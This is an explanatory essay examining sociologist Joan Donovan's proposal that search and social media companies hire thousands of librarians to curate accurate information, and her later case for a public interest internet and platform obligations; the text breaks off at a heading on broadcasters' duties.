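# Joan Donovan's proposal that technology companies hire librarians and build a public interest internet

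## What did Joan Donovan propose, and how has the proposal changed?

Joan Donovan is an American sociologist who studies media manipulation, the use of the internet to put hoaxes, propaganda and hate in front of large audiences. Since 2020 she has argued that the companies behind the biggest search engines and social networks should hire thousands of librarians, 10,000 in the best-known version, to help people find accurate information. The proposal usually takes up only a sentence in an essay or a minute of a talk. It is part of a wider argument that people have something like a right to accurate information and that somebody should be responsible for supplying it. Donovan has kept to that argument throughout, but she has changed her view of who should be responsible.

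Her interest in the subject began with protest movements. At an online event for anthropologists in November 2020, the Wenner-Gren Foundation's *Criticism Inside, Alternatives Alongside* (2020), Donovan described following the Occupy movement around Los Angeles in 2011 as a doctoral student. She was struck that activists who had all of social media available were organising by conference call. She said her big question had always been "how people get information and use it to change the world". At the University of California, Los Angeles, she then studied white supremacists' use of DNA ancestry tests. She and her co-authors presented that work on the weekend of the Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville in 2017, and more than a hundred news articles followed. She led research on media manipulation at a New York institute in 2017–18, according to Data & Society's profile page *Joan Donovan*,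 before becoming research director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy.

Donovan now teaches at Boston University. According to WVTF's *Misinformation expert Joan Donovan on the broken safeguards protecting truth* (2023), she alleges that Harvard fired her after Facebook executives objected to a presentation about leaked company papers, but Harvard denies firing her and says her project closed because it had no faculty member to lead it. She also founded the Critical Internet Studies Institute, a Boston nonprofit that "advocates for a public interest internet", according to The Conversation's author profile, *Joan Donovan*.

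### The infodemic

In March 2020 a rumour went round Massachusetts that the governor was about to order everyone to stay at home, and shoppers bought up toilet paper, pasta and peanut butter. Donovan opened her MIT Technology Review article *Here's how social media can combat the coronavirus 'infodemic'* (2020) with this episode. The World Health Organization used "infodemic" to mean so much information, good and bad, that people cannot find what they need.

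Donovan's proposal did not include librarians at this point. She wanted platforms, services such as Google Search, Facebook or YouTube that select and rank what other people publish, to "sort, rank, and prioritize true and reliable information". She also wanted emergency alert systems, which already reached phones, radio and cable television, to include social media. A month later, in *Social-media companies must flatten the curve of misinformation* (2020), she complained that the same platform systems carried financial scams and miracle products alongside medical advice and news of school closures, and wrote that correcting the record afterwards was impossible.

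Donovan worries about what she calls misinformation-at-scale, which is false or misleading content that the design of platforms delivers quickly to millions of people. Not every lie online concerns her, because she expects plenty of ordinary misinformation and thinks most manipulation campaigns fail when nobody newsworthy responds to them.

For years the platforms' main tool against it was removal. Donovan (2020), in *The True Costs of Misinformation*, a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on 1 December, recalled that in 2016 and 2017 companies mostly took posts down and closed accounts, and hardly demoted anything. By 2020 they were doing more, including putting yellow banners about the pandemic on their pages, but they kept no public record of most decisions. (The banners were not a plan, Donovan said. They were "a sticky note".)

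Removal had also become easy to plan around. The makers of a conspiracy film about the pandemic knew that it broke every platform's rules, so they put it on their own website with instructions to download and repost it. People did so thousands of times.

Fact-checkers also struggled to keep up. Donovan mentioned a BuzzFeed reporter who had written 44 debunks in two weeks and was tired. A correction can also backfire, even when it comes from a president. In *Shhhh… Combating the Cacophony of Content with Librarians*, Donovan (2021) describes a small Colombian town where, in 2014, videos of girls having seizures, supposedly after an HPV vaccination, preceded a wave of hospitalisations. Investigators attributed the symptoms to fear of the vaccine. When the president announced this at a press conference, residents became even more distrustful. This one case does not show that corrections generally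 fail, but it explains why Donovan wants good information to reach people first.

### Moderation and curation

Content moderation includes removing, demoting and labelling harmful material, while curation means finding material that is accurate, useful and in context, organising it and giving it prominence. Donovan argued for curation in a WIRED essay on 1 July 2020, addressed to companies that had recently been removing racists from their services. She wrote that without a strategy for curation, they would always be "one step behind media manipulators, disinformers, and purveyors of hate and fear" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *You Purged Racists From Your Website?*, 2020).

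In the December talk, Donovan said that people who typed "Did the Holocaust happen?" into Google at one time landed among antisemitic groups that posted on the subject every day. When she searched for white supremacist claims in her own research, the forum Stormfront came up. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, did a good job of tracking such groups, but its pages did not rise to the top. If a moderator deleted Stormfront from the results, the next result would move up, whether or not it was reliable, so someone would still have to decide that a reliable account belonged at the top.

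The two overlap, because demoting one page promotes another, and a search engine already curates in the sense that its ranking determines what people see first. Donovan objected mainly to the standard used for ranking. She argued that popular things tend to be free and that few people return to a page behind a paywall, so Google's results come to resemble "a free bin outside of a record store", with the occasional gem. She wanted an infrastructure based on knowledge instead of popularity or payment, and she thought librarians should design it.

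### How many librarians, and for whom

In the December talk, Donovan mentioned that she had already called for 10,000 librarians, who would work on curation at Google, Facebook and Twitter so that people looking for accurate information rather than opinion could find it. The idea was at least five months old by then. When she repeated it in January 2021, her footnote cited the WIRED essay.

She offered no calculation for the figure of 10,000, and the January essay mentions only "thousands of librarians". The figure is probably best read as an order of magnitude, meaning that the companies should treat curation as a major department, not a pilot project.

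Hiring librarians was one item on a longer list. *Beyond yellow banners on websites* (2020), Nieman Lab's report on the talk, describes the others: a "distribution plan for the truth" that would support public media, rules for content that reaches very large audiences, modelled on those for broadcasters, and independent civil rights audits paid for by the companies. Donovan also took the wider case to Congress, before a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) that October and before the Senate in April 2021.

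Afterwards, a student of library science asked how to join the 10,000. Donovan hoped that the American Library Association would set up a programme, and said that industry needed more librarians' voices inside it, though it pained her to say so. Ideally, "as the utopian that I am", she would have society build a broad public infrastructure to deal with these problems, and she was excited about a new lab at the University of Massachusetts that might help. "But for now we have what we have," she said. Putting librarians on Google's payroll was therefore her second choice from the start, a way to repair a system she would rather have replaced, so her later position looks much less like a change of mind.

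Donovan was more guarded about the companies in her January 2021 essay, which the National Endowment for Democracy published. She wrote that social media firms "might step up" by hiring thousands of librarians to build a model of curation that "does not rely so heavily on reactionary moderation". She evidently used "reactionary" to mean that moderators act after the harm has begun. She called hiring librarians for this purpose "perhaps the best fix", but conceded that some misinformation would outlast every intervention.

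Most of the essay's closing pages concern other people, though. Donovan asked what would happen if civil society groups, health professionals and government bodies organised around particular places and events and tried to correct misinformation within an hour of it starting to spread widely. She also told university researchers to stop spending their limited money on "glorified content moderation for companies valued in the billions", and to find methods that relied less on the platforms' data. Her own team already worked that way. She had said in December that it would meet with anybody but would not take their money or data.

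On 19 May 2022 Donovan moderated the Shorenstein Center's public discussion *Librarians and Misinformation*. The speakers included Alison Macrina, founder of the Library Freedom Project. The announcement, in the Social Science Research Council's *Librarians and Misinformation* (2022), describes librarians as "community information stewards" whom the public still trusts and who increasingly have to defend their choice of books. It calls for their perspective in debates about how companies and governments might "retool our information ecosystems". The librarians it describes serve the public in their own libraries, and it does not suggest that they work for Facebook, though an event notice is weak evidence of what Donovan herself thought in 2022.

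### From "information" to TALK

As the librarians' place in the proposal changed, Donovan also worked out how to describe what the public should get. The phrase began to take shape in the first weeks of the pandemic. By 2026 it had an acronym, TALK, for "Timely, Accurate Local Knowledge", which the Critical Internet Studies Institute uses in describing its podcast *Control Shift*.

| Date | Source | Wording | Who should act |
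|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | MIT Technology Review | "local, timely, and reliable information" | Platforms, perhaps through their advertising systems |
| 6 November 2020 | Wenner-Gren Foundation | "timely local relevant accurate information" | New plans and industries around the internet |
| 1 December 2020 | Donovan, talk | "timely, local, relevant and accurate information" | Social media companies, which "must deliver" it |
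| January 2021 | Donovan, essay | "timely, relevant, and local information" | Nobody named; the infodemic makes it hard to find |
| 2026 | Critical Internet Studies Institute | "Timely, Accurate Local Knowledge" | "Maverick frontline experts" who equip communities |

Donovan has dropped "relevant", possibly because "local" covers most of its meaning and possibly so that the acronym spells a word. "Local" has been in the proposal from the start, and Donovan's example in the December talk was a search for "how to vote", which should return the rules for the searcher's own area.

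The change from "information" to "knowledge" reflects a distinction Donovan had already made in the January 2021 essay, where she wrote that junk information is cheap to produce and profitable, while knowledge is "both expensive and not so interesting". Platforms have plenty of information but are short of knowledge, which someone has to check and organize.

*A short history of misinformation-at-scale and efforts to mitigate it*, an academic work by Donovan from 2025, also proposes TALK, as the public good that platforms systematically fail to deliver, according to a summary on the website of the media researcher Fabio Giglietto. The summary describes how companies at first would not intervene, became active during the pandemic and the 2020 election, and retreated after 2021, when Meta laid off 11,000 people and Elon Musk dismantled the teams at Twitter, now X, that had handled election integrity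 and ethics. The remedies it lists are coalitions of civil society groups, pressure from advertisers, journalists who decline to amplify hoaxes, and "pre-bunking", which means warning people about a falsehood before they encounter it. Librarians are not on the list, though the summary may have left them out. If Donovan did lose hope that companies would hire 10,000 people to curate, these staff cuts would be enough to explain why.

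### "Independent of industry"

The Critical Internet Studies Institute's *Mission and Vision* differs in emphasis from the talk of December 2020. Donovan runs the institute with Chris Gilliard, a scholar of privacy and surveillance. It aims to help the public combat misinformation-at-scale, protect communities' safety and privacy, and "build capacity for a 'public interest internet'". The institute believes that pointing out what is wrong with technology and hoping the message gets through is no longer enough, and that journalists, civil society, academics, technologists and policymakers have to develop "institutional resilience independent of industry". It takes only charitable donations. Its projects include an observatory to monitor social media and a study of how "voter vigilante" groups coordinate across platforms.

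The mission statement does not define a public interest internet, but Donovan's earlier talks suggest she means one built on the principle that people have a right to accurate information when they ask for it. At the November 2020 event, she compared the present internet to early aviation. The first people to build flying machines mostly risked their own lives, and they did not begin by building an airport. She thought the internet had reached the point of needing its airports, and she looked forward to "digital public infrastructure" as the experiment with social media came to a close. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, uses "public interest internet" for the non-commercial projects that volunteers and nonprofits already run online, whereas most of what Donovan describes has yet to be built.

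*Control Shift*, a podcast Donovan hosts with the Georgetown philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, is about who might build a public interest internet. The institute planned six episodes for 2026, on projects that get round "platform monopolization". The first season is about journalism. It presents news unions, nonprofit newsrooms and independent media as possible futures, and punk as a model of how people without much money make their own media. Here, reporters and their neighbours supply the accurate local knowledge. Neither the podcast's description nor the mission statement mentions librarians, but the call for companies to hire them isn't withdrawn in either. The two positions are compatible, since a town could have a nonprofit newsroom and Google could employ librarians who made sure that people found the newsroom's work. But a librarian on Google's payroll is not independent of industry,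 and Donovan's 2020 remark about "what we have" is still her plainest explanation of why she would accept one.

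## What would 10,000 librarians do inside technology companies?

Donovan came closest to describing the job in December 2020, when the library science student asked how to join the 10,000. She imagined someone taking "20 consistent disinformation trends" and dealing with each one specifically, and asked how they would "reformat search" so that somebody had vetted the first three to five things people saw. She did not answer the question, and said later in the session that getting accurate information to people at this scale was a hard problem that needed more research.

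In this sketch, the librarians would prepare in advance for a few subjects, such as vaccines or mail-in voting, where the same false claims come back year after year. They wouldn't read posts as they came in, which is a moderator's job. Donovan also wanted librarians to develop "taxonomies", the systems of categories that libraries use to organize their collections.

Donovan's complaint about popularity was one reason to concentrate on the top of the page. Bradshaw (2019) reports in *Disinformation optimised* that in December 2016, Google's first recommendation for the Holocaust question Donovan mentioned was a neo-Nazi site.

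Her other reason came from the sociologist Francesca Tripodi, who had worked alongside Donovan's team at Data & Society. For *Searching for Alternative Facts* (2018), Tripodi spent eight months with a Republican women's group and a college Republican group in Virginia and interviewed 30 people. Everyone she asked to explain what "doing your own research" meant began with a Google search. One woman read "the first three to five articles that pop up", which may be where Donovan got her number. A student said he remembered the first information he saw and assumed it was true, and another said Google "works as a fact checker".

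Donovan's summary was that many people believe someone has vetted the first result. That slightly overstates what the interviews showed, since the woman who read three to five articles thought they were at the top because people clicked on them. Tripodi also studied only conservatives, although she expected other people to use Google the same way. But Donovan's plan doesn't depend on why people trust the first few results, as long as they seldom look further.

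### A search for how to vote

Donovan's voting example could involve a woman who has just moved to a new county and wants to vote by mail. She has heard that the post office loses ballots, and she asks Google about it a month before the election. The table shows how the plan might work for her. Most of the steps are inferred, because Donovan described the result she wanted but said little about how to achieve it.

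| Step | Donovan's or inferred |
|---|---|
| The company puts voting on a list of about 20 subjects that attract persistent falsehoods | Donovan's, though she did not name the 20 |
| A librarian chooses sources for each county, such as the election office's page and a local newspaper's guide | Inferred |
| The librarian collects the phrases people type, including phrases from rumours, and files them under one subject | Inferred from her remark about taxonomies |
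| The search engine fills the first three to five places from the librarian's list for the searcher's area | The result is Donovan's, the method inferred |
| Ordinary ranking fills the rest of the page | Inferred |
| The librarian checks the list again when a deadline moves, and logs the change | Inferred, though Donovan wanted auditors to see records of what companies amplify |

Voting is about the easiest subject to try this on. Each county has an office whose job is to know the answer, and Donovan said that companies had very recently become willing to give local results. Vaccines are harder because, although a question about where to get one has a local, official answer, someone who asks whether they are safe may already distrust the officials whose pages a librarian would put first. One of Tripodi's interviewees, a college student, said that when search results contradicted her, she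 looked for signs that someone was deceiving her. She might see a health department's page at the top of the results as one of those signs.

### The arithmetic

*Statement of Joan Donovan, PhD* (Donovan, 2021), given to a Senate subcommittee, says Facebook had 2.7 billion active users in 2020. Ten thousand librarians would be one for every 270,000 users. No librarian could answer questions for that many people, so the plan works only if librarians divide the work by subject rather than by user.

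If 10,000 librarians were divided evenly among 20 subjects, each subject would have 500. That would be generous for the United States, which has a little over 3,000 counties, because each librarian assigned to voting could cover about six of them. But Google and Facebook operate almost everywhere, and 10,000 librarians would be spread thin across the world. If the companies wanted to cover 50 languages equally, each subject would have ten librarians per language, so ten people would have to keep up with everything written about vaccines in Bengali.

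Donovan never costed the plan. Assuming each librarian cost $150,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, which is probably high for most of the world, 10,000 would cost $1.5 billion a year. She told the same subcommittee that Google had $146 billion in advertising revenue and Facebook $84 billion. The librarians would cost about 0.65% of that total, or 1.3% if each cost twice as much. In 2024 the two companies took in more than $400 billion from advertising, so $1.5 billion would be less than 0.4%. The companies could plainly afford the plan, even though revenue isn't profit.

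Finding the librarians might be harder. The United States has roughly 140,000, including school librarians, so hiring all 10,000 there would take about one in fourteen. Some would come from the public libraries that Donovan wants to strengthen.

### Does searching correct false beliefs?

The plan assumes that people who look something up and find good sources will end up better informed. The largest body of evidence only partly supports this. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular recent news articles. Six professional fact-checkers decided which articles were false or misleading. In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen half of about 3,000 people to search online before answering. That half was 5.7 percentage points more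 likely to call a false article true, a relative increase of 19%.

The effect persisted when the researchers changed the design. In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false at first, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. The results were similar when the researchers waited three to six months, so that fact-checkers had time to publish, and when they tested only articles about COVID-19.

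In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the results Google showed people. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. To compare people who had seen different results, the researchers used reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. Belief rose among people for whom at least a tenth of the links came from unreliable sites, but not among those whose first ten links included only very reliable news sites.

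This is the best evidence for Donovan's plan, but it supports less than she hoped for. People who saw only very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched. Reliable results seem to have prevented harm without correcting anyone's beliefs. The comparison was also not randomized, because people's queries partly determined their results, and people with weaker digital skills typed worse queries.

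The results depended heavily on what they typed. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that contained "famine" without "engineered" in front of it returned no unreliable results, but 63% of those that included "engineered" returned at least one. Aslett and colleagues call such gaps data voids. Reliable publishers don't use the phrase, so the search engine can return only unreliable pages. Tripodi had found much the same on a small scale in January 2018, when her searches for "NFL ratings down" and "NFL ratings up" returned opposite accounts of whether football was losing its audience.

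Librarians have long dealt with this problem by using catalogues that direct readers from an unusual term to the heading where the books are listed. A librarian at Google could likewise connect "engineered famine" to "famine". That would probably do more good than vetting five pages about famine that the searcher's query doesn't return. But someone would have to notice the phrase first, and new rumours bring new phrases.

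*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis of the fifth experiment, supports the same conclusion. It covers 765 queries about misleading articles, 46% of which ended with the person believing the article. People who recognized an article as misleading had tried more queries, borrowed fewer words from its headline and got results from slightly better sources, with an average NewsGuard score of 87 against 83. The researchers had little success teaching better searching through changes to the interface. If people are hard to train, there is more reason to have someone improve the results for them.

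Some studies find that searching backfires, but in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search than before it, with scores falling from 2.2 to 1.9 on the researchers' index. They already doubted the videos, so some may have searched for reasons to reject them.

Donovan's plan needs a trial in which researchers put vetted sources at the top of search results for some people and not for others, and check what both groups believe. Elsweiler and colleagues review the closest evidence, which comes from laboratory studies. People were more likely to answer a question correctly when the results favored correct information, and less likely when they favored incorrect information. They also tended to click on results because of their position rather than their relevance. This suggests that changing the top results would change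 some minds, at least on questions where people don't already have a side.

### What happened to earlier curators

Technology companies have previously employed people to choose what others see. Yahoo began in 1994 as a directory of websites that people sorted by hand. It closed the directory in 2014, long after most users had switched to searching.

Facebook's experience was worse. It hired contractors to write and select items for its Trending list, and in 2016 some former contractors alleged that colleagues had kept conservative stories off it. Facebook dismissed the team that August. Within days the automated list was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly, and in 2018 Facebook dropped the feature. Twitter kept a curation team until Elon Musk cut it in the layoffs of November 2022.

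The Megyn Kelly episode suggests that Facebook's curators had been doing useful work. Facebook still chose to do without them, because it could tolerate an embarrassing false story more easily than an accusation of political bias. Donovan's much larger group of librarians would be open to the same accusation.

### Who decides what is true?

Librarians already disagree about how impartial they are. In *Incuriosity of Librarians and Media in Non-Traditional Content and Sources*, library science professors Andrews and de la Peña McCook fault their profession for ignoring the "Twitter Files", reports that claimed to expose collusion between government officials and technology companies over what people could post. The librarian April Hathcock, in *Cultivating Critical Dialogue on Twitter*, instead endorses the statement that librarianship "is not a neutral profession" and holds that questions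 of power and oppression affect everything librarians do. Someone who distrusts the profession's politics could cite either work.

The usual reply is that Google already decides what goes first, and that a trained person with a written policy would be better than a formula nobody outside the company can inspect. This is convincing for voting deadlines, but much less so for breaking political news. Weeks before the 2020 election, Facebook and Twitter restricted a New York Post article about Hunter Biden's laptop, partly because they feared it was foreign disinformation, then reversed themselves under pressure. Zuckerman (2026), in *Civic Information Architecture*, writes that many Republicans felt the companies had crossed a line. A few weeks after the episode, Donovan referred to "political propaganda" that the big newspapers had declined to repeat at the time of the laptop story. A librarian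 at Google that October would have had no settled record to check the story against, and might well have shared her view. The list of 20 subjects is safest if it leaves such stories out.

Librarians also have a professional commitment to intellectual freedom. The American Library Association's Library Bill of Rights asks libraries to offer all points of view and not to remove material because someone disapproves of it. Donovan's plan does not require librarians to remove anything. Lower-ranked results would still be available, just as a librarian who recommends one book leaves the others on the shelf. But Tripodi's interviewees were less likely to scroll past the first few results, so a web page that drops from second place to ninth loses much of its audience. In that respect, the top of a results page is more like a shelf with room for five books. Librarians do choose books for small shelves,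 and readers can ask them to explain their choices.

### Librarians as employees

Donovan gave the Senate one of the better arguments against her own proposal that technology companies hire librarians. She said social media products "cannot optimize for the public interest" because companies make their decisions for profit. She complained that Facebook's fact-checking programme, which paid reputable news outlets, was ad hoc, had done little to discourage fake news, and made it harder for those outlets to criticise a company whose money they might lose. Librarians whose whole salary came from Facebook would be in an even weaker position. Even if they compiled an excellent list of sources, an engineer could reduce its weight in the ranking because people were clicking on fewer advertisements.

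Staff inside a company can at least check its systems in ways outside critics can't. Safiya Umoja Noble, an information scholar at UCLA, found around 2009 that searches for "Black girls" led to pornography, and Google later fixed the results without announcing it. The Markup's *Are Journalists and Researchers the Real Content Moderators?* (2020) reports that its journalists found pornographic results for the same phrase years later in Google's tool for advertisers. Google removed those too. An employee responsible for the subject could have checked both systems and would have been paid for the work, which Noble pointed out journalists and scholars did for free.

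The companies have since moved further away from hiring such people. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop using fact-checkers in the United States. X no longer moderates false information that could harm people in a crisis, and it has dropped its policy against misleading claims about election results. Zuckerman attributes the companies' retreat from fact-checking to a wish to reduce their political exposure. Evidence that the work helped did not protect it: Elsweiler and colleagues cite research that found Facebook's efforts effective, and studies in which fact-checking helped people identify accurate information. (Donovan's complaint was mostly about publishers, who kept producing fake news regardless, so both could be right.)

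Curation may be less provocative than labelling someone's post as false, but Facebook's Trending team still provoked people when its work was mostly choosing stories and writing headlines. In 2020, a company under pressure over the pandemic might have hired a few thousand librarians voluntarily. It is hard to see why one would do so now unless the law required it.

### Librarians outside the companies

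Noble would bypass the companies. She has called for a non-commercial search engine in the public interest, which librarians could run. She says she has often tried to persuade large libraries to curate the open web and separate knowledge from advertising and propaganda. She compares it to slow food, which takes longer and is better for you. In the interview with The Markup, she acknowledged that librarianship has a long history of collecting on behalf of "history's winners", but she thinks libraries still hold a higher standard than the web, if only because a building has limited room. The interviewer asked her to assume the money was available, so she did not have to explain who would pay.

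Ethan Zuckerman, who runs the University of Massachusetts lab that Donovan was excited about in 2020, is more interested in who owns the places where people talk. His best example is Front Porch Forum, an email network where neighbours in each Vermont town write to each other, mostly about lost pets and tag sales. For the 2024 election, the state's public broadcaster worked with it to collect several hundred comments from every county, and used them to decide which issues to cover. The woman with the question about her ballot could ask her neighbours there, and a reporter might see her question.

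Either arrangement is closer to Donovan's ideal and would give librarians or residents independence that company employees would lack. But neither has Google's audience. Bluesky, one of the better-known refuges from X, gets about a thirtieth of X's web traffic by the figures Zuckerman quotes, and a new search engine would have to compete with one that people use without thinking. Public money has also become scarcer. In July 2025 the Trump administration took back over $1 billion from American public broadcasting, and employing 10,000 librarians at the rate assumed above would cost more than that every year.

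A smaller public version looks more realistic. Five hundred librarians working only on American voting information would cost $75 million a year at the same rate. They could work for public libraries, publish a list of sources for each county and let any search engine use it. Anyone could then inspect their choices, but Google would still decide whether to put the list at the top of its results.

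## Why should platforms have to supply accurate local knowledge?

If companies won't hire librarians voluntarily, Donovan needs a reason for the law to make them do librarians' work some other way. She gave a reason in written statements to a House committee in October 2020 and a Senate subcommittee in April 2021, though she didn't mention librarians in either. In the Senate statement, she asked regulators to place "public interest obligations" on social media newsfeeds and timelines, so that timely, local, relevant and accurate information would reach a mass audience.

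She never set the argument out in steps, but it has roughly four:

1. People have a right to accurate information.
2. Platforms make money from spreading content, whether or not it is accurate.
3. Other people pay for the damage.
4. So the law should require platforms to serve the public.

The third step has the best support and the first has the least. The argument also needs a reason why platforms, rather than taxpayers, should supply this knowledge.

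### A right to accurate information

Donovan told the Senate that a public interest internet would be based on the public's right "to access accurate information on demand". In a footnote, she cites a submission her own research team made to the United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of expression.

Existing law supports perhaps half of Donovan's argument. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information", and the US Supreme Court recognises a right to receive information and ideas. These rights mainly stop governments from interfering. They don't oblige private companies to provide anything, and they also cover plenty of false information.

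In the House statement, Donovan went further and said there was "no such personal right to be misinformed". That is fair as a remark about what people want, since few people who look up their polling place want the wrong address. It is weaker as a statement of law, because in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a ban on lying about military medals and refused to deny First Amendment protection to false statements as a class.

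The right makes more sense as a claim on society, like the right to schooling, which a legislature creates by paying for schools and giving somebody the job of running them. But on that reading, the first step is for a legislature to fund the work and assign it to someone, which doesn't yet involve Facebook.

### Do platforms profit from falsehood?

Donovan says social media companies judge themselves by active users, engagement and advertising revenue. A false post can raise all three, and novel or outrageous posts do so especially well.

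Executives from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube disputed this at the same Senate hearing. *Opening testimonies* (Hendrix, 2021) reproduces their written statements. Monika Bickert of Facebook wrote that pushing people towards extreme content was not in the company's interest, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it and unhappy users leave. As evidence, she cited a 2018 change that favoured posts from friends and family. It cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value.

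Lauren Culbertson of Twitter talked mostly about giving users choice. They could switch to a chronological timeline, and a pilot scheme let them attach notes to misleading tweets. YouTube's Alexandra Veitch came closest to Donovan's position. She wrote that since 2017 YouTube had prioritised authoritative sources on subjects such as news, even where this reduced engagement. By YouTube's count, an average of 88% of the top ten search results about the 2020 election came from authoritative news organisations.

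Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, was not persuaded. He told senators that the companies could remove the worst harms but still measured success by sessions and active users, according to Rev's *Senate Hearing on Social Media Algorithms Full Transcript April 27*. Senator Ben Sasse, the subcommittee's senior Republican, called the two accounts "ultimately not reconcilable".

They can be partly reconciled. Facebook did make a change in 2018 that reduced the time users spent on it, but in September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage. Donovan also needs to show only that companies' income doesn't depend on the truth, not that they prefer lies.

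YouTube's evidence is harder for Donovan to answer, because the company had built something like what she wanted without any law requiring it. People who searched YouTube for voter registration saw a panel linking to their state's rules. The best answer is that a company can withdraw what it offers voluntarily, as Meta and X have since done with fact-checking and election policies.

### Who pays for the damage?

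In the House statement, Donovan named four groups that deal with the effects of misinformation. Journalists had written thousands of articles debunking hoaxes instead of reporting other things. Doctors and public health workers had to answer claims that vaccines contained microchips. Civil society leaders faced campaigns that impersonated people of colour or used racism to divide voters, and philanthropists had spent tens of millions of dollars since 2016 helping their organisations prepare. The fourth group was law enforcement and first responders, who in Oregon pleaded with residents to stop phoning in false rumours during the 2020 wildfires.

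Donovan compared misinformation to secondhand smoke. Tim Kendall, once Facebook's director of monetisation, had already likened it to the bronchodilators that helped cigarette smoke cover more of a smoker's lungs, but Donovan's comparison focused on the harm to other people. She argued that legislators had to stop treating smoking as purely an individual choice once they accepted that it harmed bystanders. Families, insurers and employers had been paying for that harm. Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction.

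Oregon's emergency workers fit the comparison with secondhand smoke very well, because they had to answer the phone whether or not they used Facebook. Newsrooms fit it less well, since editors choose which hoaxes to cover and debunking them can attract readers. Donovan also did not estimate the total harm, whereas epidemiologists could count lung cancers among people who lived with smokers.

A bigger difference is that smoke damages a bystander's lungs whatever the bystander thinks, while a rumour usually does its damage by persuading someone. Restricting rumours also limits what people can say, which a ban on smoking in airports does not. The comparison is a decent argument for making platforms help pay to clean up the damage, but a much weaker one for letting regulators decide what people may read.

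### Is it a public good?

Donovan's more recent work describes timely, accurate local knowledge as a public good. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay.

Facts fit this definition well. If a county moves its deadline for postal ballots to Friday, one resident learning the new date doesn't stop the neighbours from learning it too. Anyone who reads about the change can also pass it on, because US copyright law protects an article's wording but not the facts in it.

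A paywalled investigation fits less well. Any number of people can read it, but the publisher can keep out those who don't subscribe, which makes it what economists call a club good. Donovan has noticed what this does to search. At a panel recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Countering Disinformation and Building Trust With News Consumers*, she said that whatever people can open through Google has "failed to be monetized in any other way than through advertising". (That is too sweeping, because election offices and Wikipedia publish free pages for other reasons.)

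Even a good paywall captures only part of what reporting is worth. A reporter who attends council meetings may discourage officials from wasting money, which also benefits residents who don't read the paper. Finance scholars Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found in 2020 that local governments paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more to borrow after a newspaper closed. An advocacy group puts the extra borrowing costs nationwide at $1.1 billion, according to a headline in Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026).

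Local reporting also suffers from having a small audience. Suppose a reporter costs $75,000 a year. In a county of 15,000 people, that is $5 per person, which might be good value, but if only 300 people subscribe, each has to pay $250 towards the salary. In a metropolitan area of 1.5 million, the same reporter costs five cents per person. The market can therefore leave a small county without a reporter even when residents would gain more than the reporter costs.

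Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 American newspapers closed, nearly three a week, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). The country had nearly 9,000 papers in 2004 and has about 5,400 now. There are 238 counties with no locally based news source, 26 more than a year earlier. The Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

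Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) estimates that the United States has the equivalent of 7.8 local journalists per 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002. New outlets, including 75 that opened in the past year, haven't made up for the loss.

Donovan told the Senate that social media companies "hoard advertising revenue that belongs to those who create engaging content". This is the missing reason why platforms should pay, but it is only partly right. Craigslist was taking newspapers' classified advertisements before Facebook had a newsfeed. The Local News Initiative also blames newspapers' decline on an 18% rise in the price of newsprint over the past year and on owners who retired without finding a buyer. Fewer than one in five Americans pay for news.

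The figures also show a gap in Donovan's remedy. If a county's public offices are its only source of accurate local information, platforms required to put such information at the top of a feed will have no local reporting to put there until somebody pays for it.

### What Donovan would require

The ACCESS Act, a Senate bill, aimed to increase competition by letting people change platforms without losing their contacts. In her House statement, Donovan called it worthwhile but not a solution to the infodemic. When a senator pressed her on whether she would vote to strip legal immunity from platforms that optimise for engagement, she said only that she would support "some form of bill" requiring oversight of their algorithms.

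Her talk of December 2020 was more specific. Nieman Lab describes three measures besides the librarians.

The distribution plan would have platforms work with more professional news organisations to circulate factual information, in a way that also supported public media. Donovan didn't say whether this support would be financial. If it were, platforms might drop news rather than pay for it. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada after the country passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay publishers. A tax would be harder to avoid, and Harris suggested one at the Senate hearing to fund fact-checkers, researchers and public-interest technology.

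The second measure was a rule that would apply once content reached a large enough audience. Donovan said that in broadcasting, "we have rules" for something that reaches 50,000 people, a figure she used as an example. She wanted a way to tell when misinformation, hate speech or incitement was circulating on a huge scale, and a protocol for what platforms should do next, though she didn't write one.

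At the hearing, Senator Chris Coons described a "virality circuit breaker" that would flag a fast-spreading post so that a person could check it against the platform's rules before tens of millions saw it. Bickert said Facebook already used virality to decide what to review or send to fact-checkers. Such a trigger is attractive because it doesn't depend on a post's content. But a true post from a film star would also set it off, and the reviewer would still need a standard for deciding what to do.

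Third, companies would pay for independent civil rights audits, and auditors would see records of decisions to remove, monetise or amplify content. Facebook had commissioned one such audit, which criticised it in 2020 for paying too little attention to how its algorithms fuelled polarising content. Coons wanted to know how often YouTube had recommended videos that it later removed for breaking its rules, which is a good example of what an auditor might ask for. Veitch called releasing the numbers "an interesting idea" but would not commit to it.

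### Why broadcasters have duties

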